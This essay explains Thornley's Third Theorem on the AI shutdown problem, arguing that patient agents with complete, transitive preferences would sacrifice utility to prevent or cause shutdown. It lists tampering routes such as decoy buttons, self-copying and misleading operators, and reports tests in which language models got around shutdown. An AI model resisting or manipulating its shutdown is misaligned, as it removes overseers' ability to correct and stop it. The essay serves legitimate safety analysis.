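# Thornley's Third Theorem: patience and paying to manipulate the shutdown button

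## The shutdown problem and the question the Third Theorem answers

The shutdown problem in AI safety is to design a capable artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It is hard to get all of these properties in one agent. A machine too simple to know that it has a button will not interfere with it, but it will not be much use for complicated work.

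In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, then at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, proved three theorems about agents that can interfere with their own shutdown button. The third concerns patient agents and how much they would give up to interfere. Thornley posted a preprint on 7 March 2024, and *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper on 8 April, put it online on 19 June and printed it in volume 182 (2025). According to the preprint's abstract, the theorems "show" that agents which meet a few harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, either to cause or prevent its being pressed. The journal's abstract replaces "show" with "suggest".

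The shutdown problem goes back to *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. They used "corrigibility" to mean something broader than obeying a shutdown button. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, does not deceive them, and repairs its safety measures when they break. They used the button as a small formal model of corrigibility and did not expect anyone to attach literal buttons to real agents. They also required the agent to build only subagents and successors that obey shutdown commands too, a requirement that Thornley's version leaves out.

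The problem hardly arises for existing game-playing programs. Thornley's example is MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari. MuZero does not represent the possibility of people turning it off, and could not stop them if it did, so its goals don't affect whether it shuts down. An agent's goals can affect this if it is able to disable its off-switch, copy itself to other servers or talk its operators out of pressing the button.

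The usual explanation for why an agent would do any of those things is that most goals are easier to achieve while it is running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Thornley quotes, expressed this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A task that shutdown would interrupt is enough to give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, even if it doesn't fear death. Soares and colleagues made the same point about agents that maximise a utility function, which assigns a numerical score to each outcome. They argued that for almost any such function, the agent can score higher by continuing to operate.

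Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that this reasoning goes very far. An agent may have many goals, and respect for human wishes may be among them. Staying on could therefore serve one goal without serving the whole set once the agent has weighed its goals against each other. That seems right, and it is a reason to want an argument that does not begin with a guess about the agent's goals. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven recent models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded working sessions. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and some cited unfinished work.

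The agent is required not to *cause* the pressing because an agent eager to shut down can be dangerous. Soares and colleagues pointed out that if such an agent cannot reach the button itself, it may do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. Thorstad drops the requirement, arguing that we might want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

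### Trajectories, lotteries and kinds of preference

Thornley's theorems make assumptions about the structure of an agent's preferences but few about their content. The setting is similar to that of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Time moves in discrete steps, and at each step the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, roughly one possible life of the agent.

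An agent rarely knows which trajectory an action will lead to, so it chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. A single trajectory counts as a lottery that gives it probability 1. The probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs, so if it wrongly believes that its button has come loose, we predict its behaviour using the lotteries that fit that mistaken belief. Thornley assumes only that we can model the agent as if it had beliefs and wants, which it need not have in any rich sense.

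The basic notion is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y when, informally, it ranks X at least as high as Y. Thornley defines the other relations from this one:

| Weakly prefers X to Y | Weakly prefers Y to X | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | prefers X to Y |
| no | yes | prefers Y to X |
| yes | yes | indifferent between X and Y |
| no | no | preferential gap between X and Y |

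A further assumption, which connects preferences to behaviour, is that the agent reliably does not choose an action if it prefers another available action.

The last two rows of the table are both ways of lacking a preference, and the difference between them matters. Thornley gives an example of each in a companion essay, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*. His example of indifference is a choice between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. You have no preference, but if either envelope held one more dollar, you would prefer that one. His example of a preferential gap is a choice between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, at salaries that leave you with no preference between them. If the clown's salary rose by a dollar, you would most likely still have no preference, although you would certainly rather be a clown with the extra dollar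 than a clown without it.

An agent is indifferent between two options if it has no preference between them and any improvement or worsening of either would give it one. It has a preferential gap if it has no preference between them and some improvement or worsening of one would still leave it without one. The companion essay defines the terms this way, while the journal paper uses the definitions in the table. The two sets of definitions are equivalent if weak preference is transitive and there are enough lotteries to serve as the slightly better and slightly worse options.

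Completeness is the first of three conditions on preferences that will matter throughout. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two lotteries, it weakly prefers at least one to the other. Such an agent has no preferential gaps, so whenever it lacks a preference between two lotteries, it is indifferent between them. Someone torn between accounting and clowning in the way just described has incomplete preferences.

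Transitivity is the condition that if an agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also weakly prefers X to Z. It follows that an agent that strictly prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z must also strictly prefer X to Z.

Under Option Set Independence, the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other options are available. An agent would violate this condition if it preferred tea to coffee when those were the only drinks, but no longer did when cocoa was also available. The condition lets us describe the agent's preference between X and Y without listing the other options.

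### The First Theorem: from preference to tampering

An agent might prefer that its shutdown button stay unpressed but do nothing about it. Thornley's First Theorem connects such preferences to actions. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it. Suppose it estimates the chance of a press at 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the pressing, and 90% if it tries to cause it. These numbers are illustrative, but the theorem requires the chance to be lowest when the agent tries to prevent the pressing and highest when it tries to cause it. After this step, the agent either shuts down immediately or carries on.

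Thornley proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed. The proof uses six conditions: Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Backward Induction, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, and Better Chances. Under Backward Induction, the agent predicts what it would choose at the next timestep and uses that prediction to judge its present actions. Under Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the agent does not care, other things equal, whether it has tampered with the button. Under Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, an agent that is indifferent between some lotteries is also indifferent to moving probability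 between them. Under Better Chances, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one. The proof does not assume Completeness, so the result also covers agents with preferential gaps.

Thorstad restates the same six conditions, calling Option Set Independence "Menu-Independence", and objects that the setting omits an important element, a request for the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found on the pavement, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might likewise take a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would end badly, and come to prefer shutdown. Or it might care about obeying the request, in which case it is not indifferent to tampering and one of the six conditions fails.

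Neither possibility affects the proof. If the request changes the agent's preference, the theorem still applies, and it now predicts that the agent will seek shutdown. Thorstad's objection does affect how much we can conclude about real agents, because the First Theorem alone doesn't show how often an agent will have a preference about the button. Perhaps we could build an agent with no such preference.

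### The Second Theorem: why a preference is hard to avoid

The Second Theorem makes that look difficult. Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and it lacks a preference between X and Y. Then if it prefers some option to X, it also prefers that option to Y, and if it prefers X to some option, it also prefers Y to that option. The same holds with X and Y swapped. Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y, and the result then follows from Transitivity.

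Thornley illustrates the result with an agent trained to find facts. Suppose it can run for a short or a long time before shutdown, and can find from 0 to 5 facts in either case. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least between same-length trajectories, meaning those in which shutdown comes after the same number of timesteps. That gives one ranking of six short trajectories and another of six long ones.

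There are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. If the agent lacks a preference between finding 3 facts in a short trajectory and finding 3 in a long one, then it must prefer finding 4 in a long trajectory to finding 3 in the short one, because it prefers a long trajectory with 4 facts to a long one with 3. By the same reasoning, it prefers the short trajectory with 3 facts to a long one with 2. For each short trajectory, there is therefore at most one long trajectory where the agent lacks a preference between the two. So the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has one in the other 30 or more.

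Thornley admits that the example is oversimplified. A useful agent need not rank every pair of same-length trajectories so strictly, as long as it generally prefers to find more facts. But an agent with many preferences between same-length trajectories, and no preferential gaps, will still have many preferences between trajectories of different lengths. Preventing or causing a button press often changes the trajectory's length, and by the First Theorem an agent with such a preference will act on it.

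Thornley intends the theorems partly as a guide for engineers. To be sure that an agent will not manipulate the button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions, so it makes sense to ask which conditions a useful agent could do without. Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness.

### The objection from cost

Thornley raises an obvious reply to the first two theorems. In the First Theorem's setting, the agent gives up nothing by tampering with the button. Its choice changes only the probability that the button is pressed, so if it prevents the press, it gets the same future it would have had if it had left the button alone and nobody had pressed it. The agent also has no objection to tampering itself.

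Real tampering would use up time, energy and computing power. If the fact-finding agent spends an hour persuading its operators not to press the button, it loses an hour of finding facts. Thornley calls such considerations "resource-preserving reasons" for leaving the button alone. An agent with a mild preference about the button might decide that tampering isn't worth the resources. It might also have "terminal reasons" to leave the button alone, if we could train it to dislike tampering for its own sake.

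Soares and colleagues had already used a simpler model to study an agent that must give up some payoff to tamper with the button. The agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its payoffs, and it receives a fixed payoff if someone presses the button and it shuts down. Suppose an unpressed button is worth 10 to the agent and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by giving up 1 unit of the unpressed payoff. If shutdown is worth 2, leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average and tampering is worth 8.3, so the agent tampers. Tampering to prevent a press is no longer worthwhile once shutdown is worth 7.75 or more. If the agent can also raise the chance of a press to 90% by giving up 1 unit of the unpressed payoff, it will do so once shutdown is worth more than 10.25.

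The cost of tampering therefore deters the agent when the shutdown payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. If tampering were free, the agent would have no reason to tamper only at a payoff of exactly 10. The objection has some merit, since costs turn a single safe point into a safe range, but its strength depends on how often an agent's preferences fall inside that range. Soares and colleagues' two theorems show that an agent of this kind will pay to prevent the button from being pressed if the shutdown payoff is low enough, and pay to cause the pressing if the payoff is high enough. But the theorems hold only for expected-utility maximisers whose utility function the programmers have built from a normal part and a shutdown part.

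Thornley wanted a result for a wider class of agents, about which we know little except that their preferences are complete and transitive and that they will sometimes give up something now to get more later. The Third Theorem addresses whether such an agent would reliably leave the shutdown button alone if tampering with it meant giving something up.

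## What the Third Theorem says and how the proof works

The Third Theorem is about how an agent ranks trajectories. Unlike the First Theorem, it involves no tampering actions or probabilities, so Thornley can drop four of that theorem's conditions, including Backward Induction and Better Chances. Thornley keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity, and reuses Completeness from the Second Theorem. The only new condition is Pareto Indifference, which lets trajectories be written as lists of numbers.

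### Trajectories as lists of utilities

Suppose a real number can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. Thornley calls these numbers utilities. For the fact-finding agent, the utility at a timestep could be the number of facts it finds then. A trajectory is then a list, or vector, of utilities in order of time. If someone presses the shutdown button, the list ends with "shutdown" at that timestep. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ represents a trajectory in which the agent gets utility 6 at timestep 1 and 2 at timestep 2, then shuts down at timestep 3.

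These utilities are assigned to individual timesteps, not to whole trajectories as they would be for an expected-utility maximiser. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent combines them.

A list of this kind leaves out nearly everything that happens in a trajectory. This is harmless only if the agent ranks trajectories with the same list equally. Pareto Indifference guarantees this, since it requires the agent to be indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every timestep and the button press comes at the same timestep in both.

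Pareto Indifference doesn't imply that the agent prefers higher utilities, or that it has any particular attitude to shutdown. But it does exclude some agents, such as one that dislikes tampering with the button for its own sake and whose utilities don't reflect that dislike. This agent would rank two trajectories with the same list differently if it had tampered in only one of them, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

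### What counts as patience

Thornley calls an agent perfectly patient if it never cares about the order in which its utilities arrive. Such an agent is indifferent between ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩, which contain the same numbers in a different order. The theorem needs far less than this. Under the condition that Thornley calls Minimal Patience, there is at least one trajectory ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, and some numbers e, k and l with e above 0, such that:

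1. the agent would rather have ⟨a, i−e, b, j+ke, c⟩ than ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, and
2. it would rather have ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ than ⟨a, i+e, b, j−le, c⟩.

Here i is the utility at some earlier timestep and j is the utility at some later one. The letters a, b and c stand for whatever comes before, between and after those two timesteps. They are the same in every trajectory on the list, and any of them may be empty. The amount of early utility the agent gives up or adds is e. The agent gains k units of later utility for each unit it gives up early, and would lose l units of later utility for each extra unit it took early.

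So the agent accepts one trade, in which it loses e early and gains ke later, and refuses another, in which it would gain e early and lose le later. Both trades start from the same trajectory and involve the same e.

The numbers in this example are not Thornley's. Both i and j are 10, e is 4, and both k and l are 2. Both a and b are empty, and c contains only a shutdown at timestep 3. The table gives each trajectory a one-letter name and adds the shutdown trajectory that the theorem is about.

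| Name | General form | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | ⟨a, i−e, b, j+ke, c⟩ | ⟨6, 18, shutdown⟩ |
| M | ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ | ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ |
| B | ⟨a, i+e, b, j−le, c⟩ | ⟨14, 2, shutdown⟩ |
| S | ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ | ⟨10, shutdown⟩ |

Preferring A to M and M to B is enough to make an agent minimally patient. Such an agent will give up 4 now to get 8 more later, and will turn down 4 more now if taking it means getting 8 less later.

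Thornley uses "Patience" for the same pair of preferences without fixing values for the letters, so an agent may satisfy Patience for some sets of values and not for others. Minimal Patience means that the agent satisfies Patience for at least one set. Thornley argues that a useful agent must satisfy it for many sets, and that an agent that satisfied it for none would only ever maximise utility at the next timestep. Each action starts a new timestep, so such an agent could not plan beyond its next action and would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

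### The theorem and its proof

Take any agent whose preferences satisfy Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, Completeness and Transitivity. Thornley proves that, for every set of values for which Patience is true of this agent, at least one of the following holds:

1. the agent would rather have ⟨a, i−e, b, j+ke, c⟩ than ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, or
2. it would rather have ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ than ⟨a, i+e, b, j−le, c⟩.

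In the table's terms, the agent prefers A to S, or S to B. The shutdown trajectory S is the same as M until the end of b, when the button is pressed instead of the agent getting utility j. If the agent prefers A to S, it accepts utility i−e instead of i at the earlier timestep and keeps running at the later one. If it prefers S to B, it accepts i instead of i+e at the earlier timestep and shuts down at the later one. Thornley takes these preferences to suggest that the agent would spend resources to prevent or cause the button press, which requires a further step from preferences to action.

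The proof compares M with S. By Completeness, the agent prefers M, prefers S, or is indifferent between them.

Suppose the agent prefers M, so it prefers ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. By Patience, it also prefers ⟨6, 18, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩. By transitivity, it prefers ⟨6, 18, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, so it gives up 4 at timestep 1 to avoid shutdown at timestep 2.

Now suppose the agent prefers S. By Patience, it prefers ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨14, 2, shutdown⟩, so by Transitivity it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨14, 2, shutdown⟩. It therefore gives up 4 at timestep 1 to be shut down at timestep 2.

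If the agent is indifferent between M and S, both results follow. Since it prefers A to M, it also prefers A to S, and since it prefers M to B, it also prefers S to B.

The same agent can give up utility both to avoid shutdown and to bring it about because the alternative to shutdown differs between the two cases. In the example, the agent gives up 4 to avoid shutdown when the alternative is a timestep worth 18, and it gives up 4 to bring about shutdown when the alternative is a timestep worth only 2.

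Both results can hold without exact indifference. Suppose the agent in the example adds up its utilities, and that shutdown at timestep 2 is exactly as good for it as getting some utility s at timestep 2 and shutting down at timestep 3. The totals are then 24 for A, 20 for M, 16 for B and 10 + s for S.

| Value of s | M compared with S | Gives up 4 to avoid shutdown? | Gives up 4 to get shutdown? |
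| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | prefers M | yes | no |
| 8 | prefers M | yes | yes |
| 10 | indifferent | yes | yes |
| 12 | prefers S | yes | yes |
| 17 | prefers S | no | yes |

At least one answer is "yes" for every value of s, and both are "yes" when s is between 6 and 14. The theorem doesn't determine which sacrifice a given agent will make, because that depends on how much the agent values shutdown, which the conditions don't specify.

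Thornley puts the early loss and the later gain at one timestep each to keep the notation short. The same proof works if the agent spreads its losses and gains over several timesteps.

### The general fact underneath

The theorem is an instance of a general fact about rankings, though Thornley does not put it this way. If an agent with complete and transitive preferences prefers A to B, then any third option S is worse than A or better than B (or both).

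To see why, suppose that the agent neither prefers A to S nor prefers S to B. By Completeness, it then weakly prefers S to A and weakly prefers B to S. By Transitivity, it weakly prefers B to A, which contradicts the assumption that it prefers A to B.

The fact about A, B and S is the contrapositive of a familiar property in decision theory called "negative transitivity": if x is not preferred to y, and y is not preferred to z, then x is not preferred to z. Davies (2007), in *Decision Behavior*, follows the economist David Kreps in using this as one of two conditions that define strict preference.

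Patience supplies A and B, the options at the two ends of the agent's ranking. The agent prefers A to M and M to B, so it prefers A to B, and M is used only to derive that preference. S is the shutdown trajectory, but the argument doesn't depend on what happens in S at the later timestep. We could replace the shutdown with a power cut or a change of task, and the agent would still give up early utility either to avoid that event or to get it. This is a sacrifice because S has utility i at the earlier timestep, which is e more than A has and e less than B has.

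The general fact can fail for agents that ignore small differences. Davies describes a 1969 experiment in which the psychologist Amos Tversky had people choose between pairs of college applicants. A model that violates transitivity fit 11 of the 15 participants better. In that model, people treat two applicants as equal on a trait when their scores are close, and let another trait decide. An agent like this could have no preference between S and A or between S and B, because each pair is close, and still prefer A to B.

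### Giving up 50 facts to avoid shutdown

Thornley's example again uses the agent that finds facts, which gets one unit of utility for each fact. Thornley argues that, to exceed even a low standard of usefulness, this agent should prefer finding no facts at timestep 1 and 101 at timestep 2 over finding 50 at timestep 1 and none at timestep 2, whatever happens afterwards. In particular, it should prefer ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ over ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩.

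The example also assumes, beyond the theorem's conditions, that the agent is indifferent between ⟨a, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨a, shutdown⟩ for any sequence of utilities a. In other words, a final timestep in which it finds nothing is neither better nor worse than shutting down one timestep sooner. So the agent is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, and by Transitivity it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It will give up 50 facts at timestep 1 to avoid shutdown at timestep 2 and find 101 facts then. Thornley concludes that, to prevent shutdown, it would spend all the resources it could have used to find those 50 facts.

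The extra assumption is reasonable for an agent that cares only about facts, since the agent finds the same facts either way. But it matters a lot to the example, because it fixes the value of shutdown (in the earlier notation, s is 0). This is why the example shows the agent paying to avoid shutdown, while the theorem alone establishes only that the agent would pay either to avoid shutdown or to cause it. The example doesn't need completeness either, since it assumes the crucial comparison instead of deriving it.

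Under a different assumption, the agent gives up facts to be shut down rather than to stay on. Suppose it adds up its facts and values shutdown at timestep 2 as much as finding 120 facts then. The trajectory ⟨50, shutdown⟩ is now worth 170 to it and ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ only 101, so it won't give up facts to stay on. But it prefers ⟨50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨100, 0, shutdown⟩, which is worth 100, so it would give up 50 facts at timestep 1 to be shut down at timestep 2.

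### Is there a threshold of patience?

The theorem sets no level of patience above which agents start to give up utility to affect the button, though calling agents "sufficiently patient", or "patient enough to be useful" as Thornley's introduction does, can suggest one. An agent needs to accept only one trade, and make the matching refusal, for there to be a case in which it would give up early utility to avoid or cause shutdown. A more patient agent satisfies Patience for more sets of values, so there are more such cases, and it will make larger sacrifices for the same later gain.

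Another shutdown theorem, which Thorstad discusses, does have a threshold. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent in an unfamiliar state that can shut down or go elsewhere. They take a reward function under which shutting down is best, and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. Shutting down is then no longer best, as long as the agent discounts future rewards only slightly.

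A case with explicit discounting, which Thornley does not work out, shows how patience affects the size of the sacrifice. Suppose the agent multiplies each utility by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every timestep of delay, and then adds up the results. Let n be the number of timesteps between the early loss and the later gain. At the time of the loss, the later gain of ke is worth γⁿke to the agent. It accepts the trade if this is more than e, so k must be greater than 1/γⁿ. The same calculation for the trade it must refuse shows that l must also be greater than 1/γⁿ.

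If the later gain and the later loss in the refused trade are both fixed at some amount K, patience holds for any sacrifice e below γⁿK. The next table gives that limit when K is 100.

| Discount factor γ | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 34.9 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 90.4 | 36.6 |

If γ = 0.9 and n = 1, then for any sacrifice below 90, the agent would make it either to get a timestep worth j + 100 instead of shutdown or to get shutdown instead of a timestep worth j − 100. At γ = 0.5, this holds only for sacrifices below 50. Raising γ never removes a case, because any k and l that were large enough before are still large enough.

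The theorem also covers very impatient agents. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.01 will give up 1 unit for 101 units at the next timestep, and the theorem applies to that trade. An agent is exempt only if no trade is ever good enough. For example, suppose an agent can find only whole facts, never more than five per timestep, and has γ = 0.1. It would give up one fact only for more than ten at the next timestep. It can't find that many, so it is not minimally patient.

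Making agents impatient might therefore make them safe. Thornley suggests training them with higher rewards for facts found early and lower rewards for facts found late, and calls the approach promising. But impatience also makes an agent less useful. With γ = 0.5, an agent would give up at most about 0.1 units now for 100 units ten timesteps later, so it would be a poor choice for work that takes more than a few actions to produce results. With γ = 0.99, it could do such work, but it would also give up as much as 90 units to affect whether it is running ten timesteps later. Thornley thinks the key question about impatient agents is whether we can ensure that manipulating the button always requires giving up more than they are willing to.

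## What the theorem does and does not establish

The Third Theorem is about what agents prefer, so it does not establish whether people can prevent tampering by making it require too many resources, which depends on what agents do. Thornley writes only that such preferences "suggest" a willingness to spend resources on manipulating the shutdown button.

### From a ranking to a choice

The theorem compares trajectories that the agent gets for certain. In the earlier example, the agent either gives up 4 at timestep 1 and keeps running, or keeps the 4 and shuts down. A real agent deciding whether to tamper rarely has that certainty. Perhaps nobody will press the button even if the agent leaves it alone, and an attempt to tamper may fail, so that the agent gives up 4 and still shuts down. The theorem does not include the trajectory for that last case, ⟨6, shutdown⟩.

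The First Theorem deals with chances, but its setting excludes costs. The Third Theorem relaxes this restriction, as Thornley says it will, but does so by leaving actions out altogether. The paper therefore has no theorem about a costly attempt that might fail.

To fill the gap, we need a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Suppose the agent adds up its utilities and maximises the expected total. Let v be the utility of the later timestep if the agent is still running then, and s the value it puts on shutting down instead. Tampering costs e and lowers the chance of a press from g to f. The agent will tamper if

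(g − f)(v − s) > e.

Let e be 4, v be 18 and s be 0. This agent much prefers ⟨6, 18, shutdown⟩, worth 24, to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, worth 10. But if tampering only lowers the chance of a press from 30% to 10%, the agent gains 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 in expectation and gives up 4, so it doesn't tamper. It would tamper if that lowered the chance by more than about 22 percentage points. The theorem's comparison matches the extreme case, where a press is certain without tampering and impossible with it.

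I don't think this gap is fatal to the argument. If tiny changes in probability never reverse an agent's preferences, then an agent that prefers the costly trajectory to shutdown will tamper with the button when tampering is close enough to certain to work and the button is close enough to certain to be pressed otherwise. But this condition on the agent's preferences is an extra assumption, and it leaves open how often real agents are in such a position.

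"Suggest", in the journal's abstract, is therefore a better word than the preprint's "show". The preprint's wording is older, since Thornley last revised the preprint on 9 April 2024, ten weeks before the published version came out. The preprint's abstract also says that more patient agents will incur greater costs to manipulate the button, a claim the journal's abstract omits.

### What the agent gets for its sacrifice

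The theorem does not establish that the agent would give up e merely to carry on as before, because when it gives up e to avoid shutdown, the later timestep is worth j + ke to it, not just j. For example, an agent that values shutdown at 8 would give up 4 to avoid shutdown if the later timestep were worth 18, since it prefers ⟨6, 18, shutdown⟩, worth 24, to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, worth 18. But it would not give up 4 for a later timestep worth 10, since it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 10, shutdown⟩, which is worth only 16.

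The surplus can come from something other than tampering. The agent only has to expect the later timestep to be worth 18 if it is still running, perhaps because a large batch of data is due to arrive. In practice, the theorem is about cases where a lot depends on whether the agent is running at some later time. How common those cases are depends on the agent's work.

The theorem leaves open whether a patient agent will resist shutdown or seek it. To conclude that it will resist, we need a further premise, for instance that the agent puts little value on being off. The theorem still shows that a designer cannot stop the agent from manipulating the button just by making it value shutdown more. For any trade that satisfies Patience, raising that value far enough will stop the agent from paying to stay on, but by then it will pay to be shut down.

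Finally, an agent may be willing to give up resources to manipulate the button but not have enough to succeed. Thornley's fact-finding agent might divert an hour of computing time that it could have used to find 50 facts, and an hour might not be enough to get past a well-guarded button. The resources needed depend on how people have secured the button, which the theorem doesn't specify.

### Relying on the cost of tampering

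Thornley uses the theorem to argue that we shouldn't rely on powerful agents being deterred by what they would have to give up to tamper with the button. In many reasonable-seeming scenarios, a useful agent would make large sacrifices to affect the button.

Engineers have some control over how much an agent must sacrifice to tamper with the off-switch, which is the best argument for relying on that sacrifice as a deterrent. In the inequality above, they can raise e, or bring f closer to g so that tampering achieves little. If the off-switch is on separate hardware that the agent cannot reach, even a perfectly patient agent has no reason to give up anything to tamper with it. But Thornley is concerned with agents powerful enough to interfere in many ways, including by talking to the people who control the switch. Engineers would have to know the smallest sacrifice that would let the agent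 tamper, and the most it could ever gain by doing so. The theorem doesn't show that this is impossible, but it does give us a reason not to assume that a moderate sacrifice will be enough to deter the agent.

### Training an aversion to tampering

Developers could also train the agent to dislike tampering for its own sake. Thornley imagines training an agent in an environment where it can block a person's access to the button but gets lower reward for doing so. Eventually the agent reliably lets the person through. It may have learned a general aversion to tampering, or only not to block access. In the second case, it could still build a decoy button, mislead its operators, get other agents to block access, or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Developers could train against each of these behaviors, but Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell a general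 aversion from a list of specific ones.

The aversion might also be too weak. It could prevent tampering throughout training but fail to do so in deployment, when the agent finds an opportunity much better than any it has seen before. Thornley uses the Third Theorem to support both worries. A patient agent might give up a lot to find a method of tampering that it has no aversion to, or it might be willing to overcome an aversion.

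That second use of the theorem works only if tampering lowers the agent's utility at the timestep when it tampers, in which case the aversion is part of e. Otherwise the agent violates Pareto Indifference and the theorem doesn't apply. The argument also doesn't apply to an aversion that no gain could outweigh, but no one knows how to train an agent to have one.

The case for training an aversion to tampering is better than it was for older systems, because modern models generalise. Thorstad argues, against Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if it has never come across one. A model that understands what an off-switch is for might likewise recognise that using a decoy button is tampering.

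But good behaviour doesn't always carry over. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of shutdown requests on one set of programming tasks and 11.7% on another, although the two test setups also differed in other ways. Thornley's conclusion that training an aversion can be at most part of the solution seems reasonable.

### Training impatience

Discounting limits how much an agent will give up for any single later timestep, but successful tampering could keep it running for many timesteps. A simple model, which is not Thornley's, shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent gets the same utility at every timestep, discounts by a factor γ per timestep, and puts no value on being off. Someone will press the button after m timesteps unless the agent spends all m of them preventing it. If the agent does so, it runs forever.

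If each timestep of work has utility 1, the agent gets (1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ) by working until the button is pressed and γᵐ/(1 − γ) by tampering for m timesteps. It therefore tampers if γᵐ is more than ½. With γ = 0.5 it never tampers. With γ = 0.9 it will tamper for up to 6 timesteps, and with γ = 0.99 for up to 68.

The same limit applies to honest work. An agent with γ = 0.9 would turn down a project that produced nothing for seven timesteps and then doubled the agent's output forever. This is a severe restriction because each action takes one timestep.

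Impatience would help most if tampering took much longer than useful work to benefit the agent. If getting past the button's safeguards takes hundreds of actions and the agent's ordinary projects bring benefits within fifty, a discount factor of 0.99 would deter the tampering while leaving the agent willing to do the projects. But people would have to rule out every quicker way to tamper, and misleading an operator might take only one message.

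### Armstrong's correction

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong proposed another remedy, which is to add a correcting term to the agent's utility function. The term varies to keep the agent indifferent to whether someone presses the button. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2. The term adds 8 to the value of shutting down after a press. If a better project raises the value of carrying on to 15, the term rises to 13. The agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a press, so it has no reason to give anything up to do either.

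How such an agent ranks shutdown against a particular trajectory depends on what other options it has. This violates Option Set Independence, a condition of all three theorems, so none of them applies. Thornley sees some promise in the idea but notes that Soares and colleagues had already identified several ways in which such agents fail to be shutdownable.

### From tampering to catastrophe

Thorstad asks whether arguments like Thornley's support the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. To support that claim, the arguments must show that agents resist shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic and people have asked them to stop, not just that they sometimes do.

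Thorstad discusses only the First of Thornley's three theorems. That theorem's setting contains no shutdown request, so the theorem describes only the agent's unconditional preferences, those it has before it receives any request. A request may change those preferences.

Thorstad argues that getting from the First Theorem to catastrophe requires assuming that agents are badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. Thornley does argue that it is hard to build agents that always do what we want, but that is a much weaker claim. Thorstad gives his dog as an example of an agent that does not always do what he wants but is not a threat to his life.

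Thorstad cites the pages on trained aversion, where Thornley appeals to the Third Theorem, but does not mention the theorem. Much of Thorstad's criticism still applies to it. A request might lower the value of the later timestep so far that the agent will pay to be shut down, which Thorstad would often welcome. An agent that cares about obeying requests may instead violate Pareto Indifference, in which case the theorem does not apply to it. Neither possibility refutes the theorem, but the theorem gives little support to predictions of catastrophe without further premises about what agents value.

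### Tests on language models

The best-known experiment on shutdown resistance is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2026). According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

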